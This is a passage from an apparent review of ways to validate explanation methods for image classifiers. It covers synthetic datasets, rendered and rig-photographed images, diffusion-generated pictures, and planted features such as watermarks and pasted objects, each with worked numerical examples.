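In FunnyBirds the parts define the species, so anyone can look up why a bird belongs to species 12. A photograph gets the label "dog" because a person looked at it and saw a dog in it. The rule $h$ is then a human judgement, and nobody can write down how people make it.

People agree on the label in easy cases but disagree about harder ones, such as a wolf-like hybrid, a bronze statue of a dog, a dog printed on a T-shirt, or a dog at the edge of a picture of a picnic. Their answers depend on the instructions and on which other labels they can choose from. They may also use the context. If people label a blurry animal "dog" when it is on a lead and "fox" when the same blur appears in a forest, then the label depends partly on the lead, even though a lead doesn't make an animal a dog.

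Replacing the judgement with a biological fact would settle the label but not which pixels a map should highlight. An animal is a dog because of its ancestry, which affects its ears, snout, coat and gait all at once, so almost every visible part of the animal carries some evidence. The same problem arises if a designer loads a 3D dog from a folder named "dog" and takes the label from the folder. The program would have the dog's location but not the features that distinguish it from a fox, because those depend on what all the other animals in the set look like.

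Asking people to mark the important pixels doesn't supply the rule either. Haufe and colleagues warn that a model may use complicated statistical patterns that people don't know about, so an expert could reject a correct explanation.

### Recovering the factors from photographs

Nobody can write the factors down, and *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* proves that an algorithm cannot, in general, find them from photographs alone, however large the collection.

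Let $z_1$ be the length of a dog's ears and $z_2$ the brightness of its coat, each measured from the average. Suppose they are independent and both follow a normal distribution with variance 1. On a graph with one factor along each axis, the dogs form a round cloud of points. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}$$

A round cloud looks the same from any angle, so each new factor also has variance 1. Their covariance is $\tfrac12(\mathrm{Var}(z_2) - \mathrm{Var}(z_1)) = 0$, and because they are jointly normal, they are independent. A second drawing program could therefore start from $u_1$ and $u_2$, turn them back into ears and coat, and draw the dog. It would produce each picture exactly as often as a program that starts from $z_1$ and $z_2$, so no number of pictures could reveal which program made them.

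Changing one factor means something different in each of the two programs. A dog with $z = (1, 0)$, which has long ears and an average coat, is $u = (0.71, -0.71)$ in the new factors.

| Intervention | Resulting ears | Resulting coat |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sign of $z_1$, keep $z_2$ | short (−1) | average (0) |
| Reverse the sign of $u_1$, keep $u_2$ | average (0) | dark (−1) |

The two programs also express the labelling rule differently. If the label is 1 for dogs with longer ears than average, the rule depends on one factor in the first program, $z_1 > 0$, and on both factors in the second, $u_1 > u_2$. An explanation that names a single cause is therefore correct for the first program but incomplete for the second.

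The theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, whether or not they are normally distributed. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, one can convert each to a normal variable, rotate, and convert back. In infinitely many such alternatives, every new factor depends on every old one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help.

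People know from handling dogs, not from the distribution of the pictures, that ear length is a more natural factor than "longer ears with a paler coat". The theorem doesn't rule out using such knowledge. It concerns arbitrary generating processes, and according to the commentary, real ones may have structure that leads an algorithm towards the right factors in practice. Extra information can also help, such as pairs of pictures that differ in one factor, or video in which a dog turns its head but its coat stays the same. Labels could also settle which factors are right in the ear example if one assumes that the true rule uses only one factor, but the test was supposed to rest on knowing such things for certain. Haufe and colleagues similarly note that observations alone generally don't identify the causal model behind them.

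### Checking that the match is good enough

If someone claims that a program's images are distributed like photographs, the first difficulty is to say which photographs. Ruderman took his in a New Jersey wood in spring and says there is no "right" collection, because each environment has its own statistics. Mumford and Gidas wonder whether a universal model of images makes sense, and whether it would still apply if we lived in another century or had eyes hundreds of times larger. For a classifier, the natural choice is the collection that supplied its training images, which reflects what people chose to photograph, upload and keep.

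The comparison then has to rely on samples, which can miss cues that a network would learn. Suppose that one ImageNet photograph in 10,000 has a particular watermark and the generated images never do. A check of 10,000 real photographs has a 37% chance of finding no watermark. But the whole collection would contain about 140 watermarked photographs. If they all belonged to one of its 1,000 classes, they would make up a tenth of that class, which is plenty for a network to learn from.

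A tester who suspects watermarks can look for them. Cues that nobody has thought of are harder to find, and the 150,528 values in an image form about 11 billion pairs and 570 trillion triples that could contain one. Real and generated images can match on every pair and still differ on triples. For example, suppose three patches are each equally likely to be bright (+1) or dark (−1). In the real images their product is always +1, and in the generated images all three are independent. Any two patches are independent in both sets, so every average and every correlation between two patches matches. A network could still identify a generated image with certainty whenever the product is −1, which happens in half of the generated images.

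A reasonable goal is a generative model that reproduces the cues classifiers use, even if it doesn't match real photographs perfectly. But building one requires knowing those cues, and finding them is the purpose of the explanation methods under test. If those methods were already known to be accurate, the generated images would be unnecessary.

We can train one network on real photographs and another on generated ones and compare their accuracy, but the evidence is inconclusive because the networks could be equally accurate while using different features. Haufe and colleagues accept that benchmarks with known answers can only partially validate a method, since no benchmark covers every realistic setting, and they recommend mathematical analysis as well.

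### Why it works better for sea temperatures

Climate researchers have come closer to a realistic test. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated maps of how far sea surface temperature departs from its usual value for the season. They used real monthly records to calculate the correlations between all 458 grid points on the map, then drew a million artificial maps from a Gaussian distribution with those correlations.

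They then invented the quantity for a network to predict, which stands for something like the climate of one region. It is a sum with one term per grid point:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458})$$

Each $C_i$ is made of straight segments, bends at five points and passes through the origin, so warm and cold departures can have effects of different sizes, as they do with El Niño and La Niña. Because the terms add up, the contribution of grid point $i$, compared with a normal sea, is exactly $C_i(x_i)$. The zero baseline here means the usual temperature for the season, whereas in a photograph it means a black image, which is not a normal photograph.

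After training on 900,000 maps, the network explained slightly more than 99% of the variation in the remaining 100,000, compared with 65% for a linear model. Integrated Gradients, one version of LRP and two similar methods produced explanations whose correlation with the true contributions averaged about 0.8. The average correlation was almost zero for the plain gradient, which measures sensitivity to small changes rather than contributions. Another version of LRP highlighted important regions but did not distinguish those that raised the output from those that lowered it.

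When applied to $F$ itself with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients returns $C_i(x_i)$ exactly, as the formula for a sum shows. Its average of 0.8 on the network must therefore fall short of a perfect score almost entirely because the network differs from $F$. Neighbouring parts of the ocean have similar temperatures, so a network can probably shift credit from one grid point to the next with little effect on its predictions, much as it can use either of two patches that always agree. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that the network and the function will never match exactly. Their comparison shows how much this can matter, since the same method averaged only 0.55 on the linear model, compared with 0.8 on the network.

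The researchers chose the Gaussian distribution as a reasonable proxy for real sea temperatures. They did not try to show that it matches real temperatures in every respect, and they concede that a sum of separate terms may not represent more complex physical systems. Still, the artificial maps have the spatial correlations of real ones, every input has a name, and the rule is known.

A generative model of temperature maps is possible because each grid point is the same patch of ocean in every map. The inputs can therefore serve as the factors, and nobody has to recover hidden causes from them. Much of the structure also lies in smooth correlations between fixed places, which a Gaussian distribution can express. In photographs, the structure that matters for recognition comes from objects that move around the frame and hide one another. The same pixel shows different objects in different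 photographs, so its correlations with other pixels average over many objects. A Gaussian can be fitted to photographs, but its samples look like clouds, and no rule for "dog" can be applied to them.

The follow-up study, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), had to deal with this difficulty in image classification. It tests explanations of a convolutional network that correctly classifies slightly more than 99% of its test images, which contain synthetic shapes.

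## How close do rendering, laboratory rigs and learned image generators come?

Three methods produce images that look more like everyday photographs than those in FunnyBirds and still give the experimenter some control. A rendering engine draws scenes from 3D models, a laboratory rig photographs real objects under known settings, and a learned image generator makes pictures from a written prompt. The table compares the three methods on the four requirements for a known answer.

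| Images | Separate factors | Written rule | Known place | Like photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered scenes | yes | for invented labels | yes | partly |
| Photographs from a rig | yes | for invented labels | partly | real, but of one small scene |
| Output of a learned image generator | only by request | no | no | often hard to tell apart |

An invented label is one the experimenter defines from the factors, such as "the elephant stands on a road". Nobody has a rule that defines "elephant" itself, even for computer-generated images.

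### Rendered scenes

*PUG* (2023) presents image sets that researchers at Meta and in Montreal rendered with Unreal Engine, a program for making video games and films. PUG: Animals shows 70 animals in 64 settings, at 3 sizes, with 4 surface textures and from 4 camera angles. The set contains all 215,040 combinations, so no factor predicts another.

Even so, the setting can affect a network's output. A network trained on 50 of the settings correctly labelled over 99% of its training images, but only 80% of the images from the other 14 settings. The setting had no link to the animal during training, so a map that marks part of the background could be faithful to this network and still contradict the data truth.

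Unreal Engine takes about a second to render one image, and 64 graphics processors finished the whole set in about an hour. But the rendering time grows quickly with the number of factors. PUG: ImageNet covers 151 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with 724 3D models, and varies the background, size, texture, lighting, camera angle and orientation. Rendering every combination would produce about 6.6 billion images and take the same processors over three years. The dataset instead varies one factor at a time, which reduces it to 88,328 images but means it can't show how two factors interact.

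Good 3D models also require money and labour. The researchers bought some, took others from an online library and selected them all by hand. They warn that the library's models vary a lot in quality.

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) used 3DB, a tool that lets users change several factors together, and found an interaction between factors. A standard network usually recognised a rendered orange at double size, but failed when the orange appeared in one well-lit mountain scene. 3DB also saves a mask of each object, and it can save a map that links each pixel to a spot on the object's surface.

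The tool makes it quick to test a guess about what a network uses. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that the network recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside of the mug was visible. They suspected it relied on seeing coffee, because mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain it. So they rendered the same mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network gave the same answer for every mixture from only 20.7% of the viewpoints. The experiment took one person less than a day.

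That network had learned from photographs, so the result is evidence about its ordinary behaviour only if it responds to renders as it does to photographs. PUG: ImageNet gives reason to doubt this. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four networks on ImageNet photographs and on renders in which one factor varies.

| Network | Photographs | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
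| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 34.6 | 8.9 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

These drops in accuracy have more than one cause. An object with the wrong texture or in strange light would be hard to recognise in a photograph too. But accuracy also falls by at least 22 points when only the size varies, so the 3D models or the rendering probably account for part of the gap.

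A network's accuracy can be higher or lower on rendered objects than on photographs. Leclerc and colleagues rendered objects in easy poses on a white background and compared the network's accuracy on these images and on ImageNet photographs of the same class. The network got 100% on the rendered baseball and 66% on photographs of baseballs, but 17.5% on the rendered bowl and 84% on photographs of bowls. A single 3D bowl doesn't represent the variety of bowls that people photograph.

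A better comparison uses renders and photographs of the same objects in the same positions. Leclerc and colleagues obtained a 3D model of a real room and of the objects in it. For each object, they picked five rendered scenes that the network labelled correctly and five that it got wrong. They then recreated these scenes in the room, using a phone app to help match the positions, and photographed them. For 85% of the photographs, the network was right or wrong as it had been on the matching render. If its results on the renders did not predict its results on the photographs, the agreement would be about 50%, because the network had mislabelled half the renders.

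This is good evidence that a careful render can stand in for a particular photograph. However, Leclerc and colleagues had to adjust the textures by hand, and the network's results on the render and the photograph still agreed less often for metal objects such as the hammer. The network could also classify both pictures correctly for different reasons. And copying a scene doesn't show how often such scenes occur, which a generative model of photographs would need to include.

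### Rigs that take real photographs

A laboratory rig produces real photographs, so their realism is not in question. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (Gondal et al., 2019) introduced MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm with an object. *Function Contrastive Learning of Transferable Meta-Representations* (2020) lists its seven factors: 6 object colours, 6 shapes, 2 sizes, 3 camera heights, 3 background colours and 40 positions for each of the arm's two joints. That makes 1,036,800 combinations. MPI3D comes in three versions: real photographs, realistic renders and simple renders.

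Because the photographs cover every combination, each one has 93 partners that differ from it in a single setting. An experimenter could subtract a photograph from one of its partners to see which pixels that setting affects, including any shadow or reflection, though camera noise would make the result slightly less precise. The experimenter could also easily build in a shortcut by labelling the photographs by object shape, keeping mostly those in which each shape appears against its own background colour, and training a classifier on them.

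Few image sets offer this much control over real photographs. But every photograph in this set shows the same arm, with one of six shapes in front of one of three backgrounds, so a method that works here has been tested on very little of what makes photographs difficult.

Gamella and colleagues (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, built physical devices for testing algorithms. The one that takes pictures is the light tunnel, a box with a coloured lamp at one end, two rotating polarizers in the middle, and light sensors and a camera. A polarizer lets through only light that vibrates in one direction. With ideal polarizers at angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the light that gets past both is

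$$I = I_0\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$$

where $I_0$ is the light that gets past the first. When the angles differ by 60 degrees, a quarter of this light remains. An image of a lamp at full power would then be as bright as one of a lamp at quarter power with the polarizers aligned. If brightness were the only clue, a network could not tell which of the two had happened, although the experimenter would know.

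Even for this box, Gamella and colleagues have only approximate models of how the camera forms an image. That matters less here than it would elsewhere, because anyone can turn the polarizer and take another picture to see the effect of a different setting, so the device itself takes the place of the drawing program $g$.

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) uses such a tunnel to test methods that try to recover causes from images, in this case the lamp's red, green and blue levels and the two angles. The researchers repeated the experiments with a simulator that takes the same five inputs, so that any difference in results would come from details of the real optics. They point out that the relations among the five inputs are still artificial, because the experimenter chooses them.

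The tunnel is poorly suited to testing heat maps, because changing the lamp's colour or the polarizers can alter the light across the whole picture, leaving no region to mark as the right answer. It could better test explanations that name a factor, such as the lamp's colour. Recent work has used the tunnel for other purposes. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026), for example, uses its variables to test whether predictions hold up when conditions change.

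### A specified process without named factors

Learned image generators offer far more variety. One kind, the GAN (generative adversarial network), turns random numbers into an image in a single pass, after training against a second network that tries to tell its images from photographs. Most generators that follow written prompts are diffusion models. During training, a diffusion model receives photographs with noise added and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise $x_T$ and removes a little at a time:

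$$x_{t-1} = a_t x_t - b_t\,\hat\varepsilon(x_t, t, p) + c_t\,\xi_t$$

Here $\hat\varepsilon$ is the network's estimate of the noise, $p$ is the prompt, $\xi_t$ is a little fresh noise, and $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ are fixed numbers. After the last step, $x_0$ is the image.

A learned image generator is completely specified, since anyone with the code and weights can run every step, and the same random numbers will produce the same picture. But it lacks the named factors that the tests require. Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used model, starts from 65,536 random numbers to make an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and none of them represents the length of a dog's ears. The prompt can mention ears, but the word's effect on the image depends on billions of weights that nobody can interpret.

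One could even use the generator to calculate the right label. In principle, a diffusion model gives any image one probability under the prompt "breed A" and another under "breed B", and choosing the breed with the higher probability is the Bayes-optimal rule when there are equal numbers of generated pictures of each. But the calculation runs through the whole generator, so it wouldn't show whether the ears or the lawn made one breed more likely. Finding that out would require explaining the generator, which is the same problem as explaining the classifier but with a larger network.

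An experimenter who checks explanations with generated pictures is using one opaque network to check another. Whether this works depends on how realistic the pictures are and how closely they match the instructions given to the generator.

### How real the pictures look

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a public website in which people tried to tell generated pictures from photographs. Across all phases, 50,444 participants gave 749,828 answers. The main phase had 37,568 participants, 149 photographs and 450 pictures from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Participants were right about 76% of the time on generated pictures and 74% of the time on photographs.

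The experimenters made the task difficult by choosing the 450 pictures from more than 3,000 for their realism, and they excluded from these averages any image with over 90% correct answers. Even so, 34% of the people who saw at least ten images got nine or more of the first ten right, compared with about 1% expected from guessing. The experiment took place in 2024 and used generators released by then, so these figures are already out of date.

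For testing explanations, the traces a network can detect matter more than those people can see. Kamali and colleagues cite a study in which the accuracy of automatic detection fell only from 90% to 85% after cropping, resizing and compression, so generated pictures contain traces that a program can learn. If all the pictures are generated, a trace that appears in every one does no harm, but it becomes a shortcut if one class has more of it, for example if the generator gives floppy ears a waxy texture more often than pointed ones.

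Researchers usually measure realism with a formula instead of asking people. The most common score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It runs photographs and generated pictures through Inception-V3, an older ImageNet classifier, and compares the classifier's internal numbers for the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_s - \mu_r\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_s + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_s\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

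The means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ have the subscript $s$ for generated pictures and $r$ for real ones, and a lower score is better. The formula compares only the averages and pairwise covariances of the underlying numbers, so generated and real pictures could still differ in patterns of three or more numbers even if the score were zero.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared 17 such scores with the judgements of over 1,000 paid participants on pictures from 41 generators. No score in use at the time closely matched human judgement. People found pictures from diffusion models the most realistic on three of four image collections, yet FID often ranked GANs higher. Stein and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Inception-V3, which seemed to respond mostly to things other than the face in pictures of faces. Replacing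 it with DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images, made the scores agree more closely with human judgement.

The evidence for where Inception-V3 looks comes partly from gradient-based heat maps, a kind of explanation whose accuracy is in question here. But the better agreement with people doesn't depend on those maps.

FID can also improve when the generator hasn't changed. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023) selected pictures from one face generator so that each Inception-V3 label was as common among them as among the photographs. This improved the FID by 5.7%, from 2.81 to 2.65.

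A newer method scores each kind of fault separately. Tang, Lagzian and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Evaluation of AI-Generated Content with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders*, trained 250 modules, related to sparse autoencoders, to detect visual patterns such as horses or distorted hands. A language model that takes images as input described each pattern, and 5,309 of 3.75 million candidates passed an accuracy check. Human annotators agreed with the resulting detections 93% of the time.

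Of eight generators, FLUX broke the fewest physical rules and DALL·E 3 matched its prompts best, though its pictures were less varied. The generators drew similar content, with an average correlation of 0.74 between their patterns, but the correlation for faults was only 0.31. This suggests that it would be worthwhile to repeat a test with a second generator, which would tend to make different mistakes. However, Tang and colleagues' detectors are themselves explanations of what is inside a network, so anyone who used them to approve pictures for testing explanations would have to trust one kind of explanation to test another.

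### Whether the pictures show what the prompt asked for

PUG's developers preferred a rendering engine partly because image generators sometimes fail to follow parts of a prompt. GenEval, a common test for this problem, has 553 prompts such as "a photo of a blue carrot". According to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), the prompts come from templates that combine random objects, colours, numbers and positions, and a model generates four images for each one. The score is the share of images that an automatic evaluator accepts.

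*ComfySearch* (January 2026) reported 74% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 80% for Janus-Pro-7B and 82% for its own system, which assembles chains of image tools. By May, *EPIC* (2026) reported 90.0% for a method that uses a language model to guide image generation, and two rival methods scored higher.

*EPIC* nevertheless gives this result little weight, because the best systems are close to the maximum score and the evaluator no longer suits current pictures. An audit of pictures the evaluator rejected found disagreements over colours, counts and positions, so some of the remaining failures are probably the evaluator's mistakes. A successor, GenEval 2, is meant to correct this drift.

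These prompts specify very little, whereas a set of dog pictures would need the right ears, coat, pose, background and light in the same image. If a generator got each of these right 90% of the time, independently, all five would be right in only 59% of the pictures. Tang and colleagues found that, for all eight generators, the most common mismatch was in the surroundings. This is a problem because shortcuts often lie in the background.

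Image generators can also add content that the prompt didn't ask for. *T2LSC-Bench* (2026) tests this with words that should appear only as writing on a particular object. If the prompt asks for a shop sign that reads "OCEAN" and waves appear in the street, the word's meaning has leaked out of the sign. The benchmark's leakage rate is the share of pictures in which this happens, and a second rate counts only the pictures with correct lettering. The second rate is useful because a generator could draw the sign perfectly and still add waves to the street.

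*When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) measures leakage without human judges. A text detector finds the writing and covers it, and then CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text, compares the rest of the picture with the word. The researchers also generate the same scene with a made-up word and with neutral text, to account for any resemblance the scene would have had anyway, such as a street that looks a little like an ocean. The text detector and CLIP are both networks that make errors of their own, which can distort the measurement of the generator's errors.

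### A collar that leaks

Suppose an experimenter wants a classifier that relies on a red collar. The prompt is "a dog with a red collar" for class 1 and "a dog" for class 0, and the two classes are the same size. The generator draws the collar in 90% of the class 1 pictures and 5% of the class 0 pictures.

The best rule that uses only the presence of the collar is to answer 1 when there is one and 0 when there isn't. Its accuracy is

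$$\tfrac12(0.90) + \tfrac12(0.95) = 0.925$$

A network that reaches 98% accuracy must be using something besides the collar. The collar points to the wrong class in 75 of 1,000 pictures, but the network makes only 20 mistakes, so it gets at least 55 of those 75 right from other evidence. The words "red collar" may also have added more sofas, closer views or softer light to the pictures, and the generator keeps no record of this. A tester who marked only the collar as correct would penalise a map for showing what the network used.

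Lower accuracy would not show what the network is using either, because a network with 90% accuracy could be using the collar or the sofas.

Discarding the pictures with the wrong collar status doesn't guarantee that a classifier will rely on the collar alone. Suppose a second network catches 95% of those pictures and wrongly discards 5% of the good ones. The collar then predicts the class in about 99.6% of the remaining pictures, so a classifier could reach 98% accuracy using only the collar. But it might still use the sofas, which remain in the pictures. The filter may also add a new cue, for instance by keeping mostly large, well-lit collars. A drawing program avoids these problems because it can draw the same dog with and without the collar, without changing the sofa.

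### Editing a picture to explain a classifier

Learned image generators can attempt the same thing by editing a picture. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, use such edits to explain classifiers. A language model that can read images first lists attributes for the subject, from general ones such as "beard" to specific ones such as "goatee". Stable Diffusion XL then adds each attribute $s$ to a set of $N$ pictures, and the method averages the classifier's score $C$ over the results:

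$$f(s) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(g(x_i, s))$$

It keeps the highest-scoring attributes and searches for more specific versions that score even higher. For a classifier that estimates age, it produces a ranked list of facial features, with an edited picture for each.

The ranking is correct only if each edit changes nothing but the named attribute. Suppose that adding a beard moves a classifier's score towards "old" by 0.20 on average. If the edit also adds wrinkles to 30% of the faces, and wrinkles alone move the score by 0.40, then wrinkles account for 0.12 of the 0.20, and the beard's measured effect is more than twice its real effect of 0.08. Kazimi and colleagues set a threshold that controls how far an edit spreads through the picture, and they adjust it for each subject, so the amount of unintended change may depend on this choice.

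Goyal and colleagues drew the bars themselves, so they could tell that edited pictures gave only about half the true effect of colour. For faces, there is no true value to compare with. Kazimi and colleagues' method is also limited to cues that the language model lists.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

Generated pictures may be more useful for a less demanding task. Some explanation methods describe in words what a single unit, or neuron, of an image network responds to, such as "polka dots". Collecting photographs for every phrase such a method might produce would be hard, so *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses generated pictures instead.

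The tester first uses Stable Diffusion XL to generate a set of pictures from the description, then runs the network under study on these pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs, recording how active the neuron is for each image. The main score for comparing the two groups is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control photograph does. For example, if the control activities are 1, 2 and 4 and the generated activities are 3 and 5, the generated picture has the higher activity in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. An unrelated description should get about 0.5.

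Kopf and colleagues checked the test on the output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, where each neuron stands for a known class. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for correct class names and between 0.44 and 0.49 for random ones. The neurons were slightly more active for generated pictures than for photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped a great deal.

The check is encouraging but easy. It shows that the test can distinguish "coffee mug" from an unrelated class, but the methods the test is meant to evaluate may differ over closer concepts, such as "mug" and "handle". The check also covers only the output layer, since neurons in the middle of a network have no predefined meaning to compare with.

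For those neurons, the tester has to assume that the generator draws what the description says, with enough variety to represent the idea, and that the network reacts to the pictures as it would to photographs. The tester also has to assume that the pictures contain little else that could activate the neuron, which is probably the weakest assumption.

Take a neuron that responds only to grass, and a method that describes it as "cow". Suppose 90% of the generated cows stand on grass and 10% of the control photographs contain grass. If chance decides the pairs in which both images have grass or neither does, the wrong description gets an AUC of

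$$0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac12(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.90$$

The correct description, "grass", would score 0.95 even if every generated picture showed grass. Both scores look excellent, and the difference between them is small enough to miss in a modest sample. A prompt for a cow on bare concrete would help if the generator produced that scene.

A low score is ambiguous too. Kopf and colleagues found that descriptions of neurons were generally less accurate for early layers than for later ones. Early neurons often respond to simple features, such as edges at a certain angle. A generator may not draw these well on request, so it could account for part of the difference.

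Some newer methods use generated pictures both to describe neurons and to test the descriptions. *LINE* (2026) describes neurons with the help of generated pictures, then uses CoSy to measure the quality of the descriptions. If a generator always draws "polka dots" with the same glossy surface, a neuron that responds to gloss could be described as responding to polka dots, and that description could score well in the test for the same wrong reason. Using a different generator for the test would reduce this risk. Photographs would be an even better check for descriptions where someone can find enough of them.

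## What can be tested on real photographs, and do synthetic results carry over to them?

A researcher can take a real photograph and control one part of it, rather than generate the whole image. The researcher can paste in an object, stamp a watermark on the photograph or join it to others in a mosaic. An added object or watermark is a planted feature, like the shapes that Clark and colleagues drew on ImageNet crops.

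### Objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photo collection and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests from another. Their benchmark, BAM, has 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations of 10 object classes and 10 scene classes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

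When they removed the objects, the object network could only guess, while the scene network lost no accuracy. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the reverse happened. A pasted dog therefore matters more to the object network than to the scene network. This is knowledge of relative importance only, because the scene network might still use the dog a little. So Yang and Kim compare pairs of maps instead of defining a correct one. They use three scores:

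- The model contrast score is the average attribution on the object in the object network's maps, minus the same average for the scene network.
- The input dependence rate uses only the scene network. It is the share of images in which a region gets less attribution with the pasted object than with the original piece of scene. Random regions would score about 50%.
- The input independence rate starts from a pasted dog whose pixels a program has adjusted until the network's output is nearly the same with and without it. The score is the share of images in which adding this dog changes the region's attribution by less than 10%.

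TCAV had the highest contrast score, closely followed by Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on the other two scores, which can't be computed for TCAV because it doesn't explain single images. With most of the remaining methods, the adjusted dog changed the attribution by more than 10% in over 80% of the images. The plain gradient had a low contrast score, though, so whether it looks like a good method depends on which score is used.

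The independence rate assumes that a correct map won't highlight the adjusted dog, because the dog leaves the network's output unchanged. This assumption is doubtful. Suppose the output is $u - v$, and the dog raises both $u$ and $v$ by 1. The dog has then added two pieces of evidence that cancel out, so a map that highlights it would be correct but would still lower the score.

In another experiment, the dog appeared in every bamboo forest image and in a varying number of the other scene classes. Removing the dog generally reduced the network's accuracy less when more classes contained it. TCAV and Grad-CAM followed this trend most closely.

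### A mark that the network has to use

If every bamboo forest contains a dog and no other scene does, a network can use the dog, the bamboo or both. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to BAM in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* The removal experiment partly answers it by showing that the dog affected those particular networks. But Zhou and colleagues found the problem in practice when they trained a network on another team's dataset, in which dogs and birds each had their own background. The network was accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together.

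Their remedy is to remove everything else that could predict the label. For example, an experimenter can take photographs of two similar birds, the common tern and Forster's tern, and replace each label with 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. Nothing in the photographs now predicts the label, so a network will be right on only half of new ones, on average. The experimenter then stamps a watermark on every photograph whose new label is 1. If a network trained on these photographs labels 95% of new ones correctly, it must be using the watermark. With 200 test photographs, the chance of getting 95% right by guessing is less than 1 in $10^{43}$.

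The coin can also be biased, so that a photograph keeps its true label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the wrong one. A network that ignores the watermark then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with a fair coin and one of five marks: a watermark, a blur, added noise, a brightness change, or a hue change. For the roughly 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they measured the share of attribution inside the marked region, using the same formula as IMA. They counted this region even in photographs without the mark, as XAI-TRIS does.

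They expected a share close to 100%, but none of the five methods they tested reached it consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image. On average, a pixel inside the region thus got about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside.

The expected figure of 100% is probably too strict. The coin tosses guarantee that the network needs the marked region, but it may also use pixels outside that region as suppressor variables, so some of the missing 31% may be correct. This explanation is less plausible for a watermark, which a network can recognise without using the surrounding pixels.

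The maps also tended to miss an absent watermark more often than a present one, so a user could misunderstand why the network gave the answer associated with no watermark. In a further test, SHAP gave more attribution to larger watermarks, while the other methods showed no consistent trend with visibility. No method was reliable on the marks people would otherwise overlook, which are the ones they most need explained.

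With a biased coin, the network can use both the bird and the mark, so the mark's correct share of the attribution is less obvious. Shapley values give a range for it. Suppose $r = 0.8$ and the network is always right. Its accuracy is 0.5 with no information, at most 0.8 with the bird alone and 1 with the mark. Averaged over the two orders of adding the bird and the mark, the mark's contribution is at least $\tfrac12(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.35$ of the 0.5 gain in accuracy, or 70%. As $r$ rose, SHAP's attribution to the watermark fell, as it should, but its attributions to the other marks showed no such trend, even though SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values.

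Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their chosen explanation method before applying it to the network they care about. To do this, they would train another network that must use a known mark and check that the method finds the mark.

### One watermark, three networks

All the networks in that analysis used the mark. A good method should also show when a network doesn't rely on the mark, and *Feature salience* tests this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in a third, none did.

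The networks trained on the uneven set learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC (the chance that a network gives a random dog a higher dog score than it gives a random cat) was 0.92 on photographs like their training data but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained on the even set had an AUROC of 0.89 in both cases.

The maps barely reflected this difference. All five methods made the watermark's area much brighter whenever a test photograph had the watermark, whichever networks they were explaining. The presence of the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the area's relative importance, while its link to the label during training explained at most 3%. An edge filter gave similar maps.

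A map that highlights the watermark can be faithful. When half the test photographs had a watermark, the AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87, so those pixels did influence their outputs. But these maps would be little help to someone looking for shortcuts.

### Mosaics

Focus, one of the tests that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues review, joins photographs of different classes into a mosaic and measures how much of the attribution for one class, such as "dog", falls on the photographs of that class. It works with any collection of labelled photographs and doesn't require a planted mark or a new network.

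Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, point out a weakness in the mosaic test. If two quarters of a mosaic show different breeds of dog, the second dog may raise the network's score for the first breed. A map that highlights both dogs could then be right, but the test would count the second as an error.

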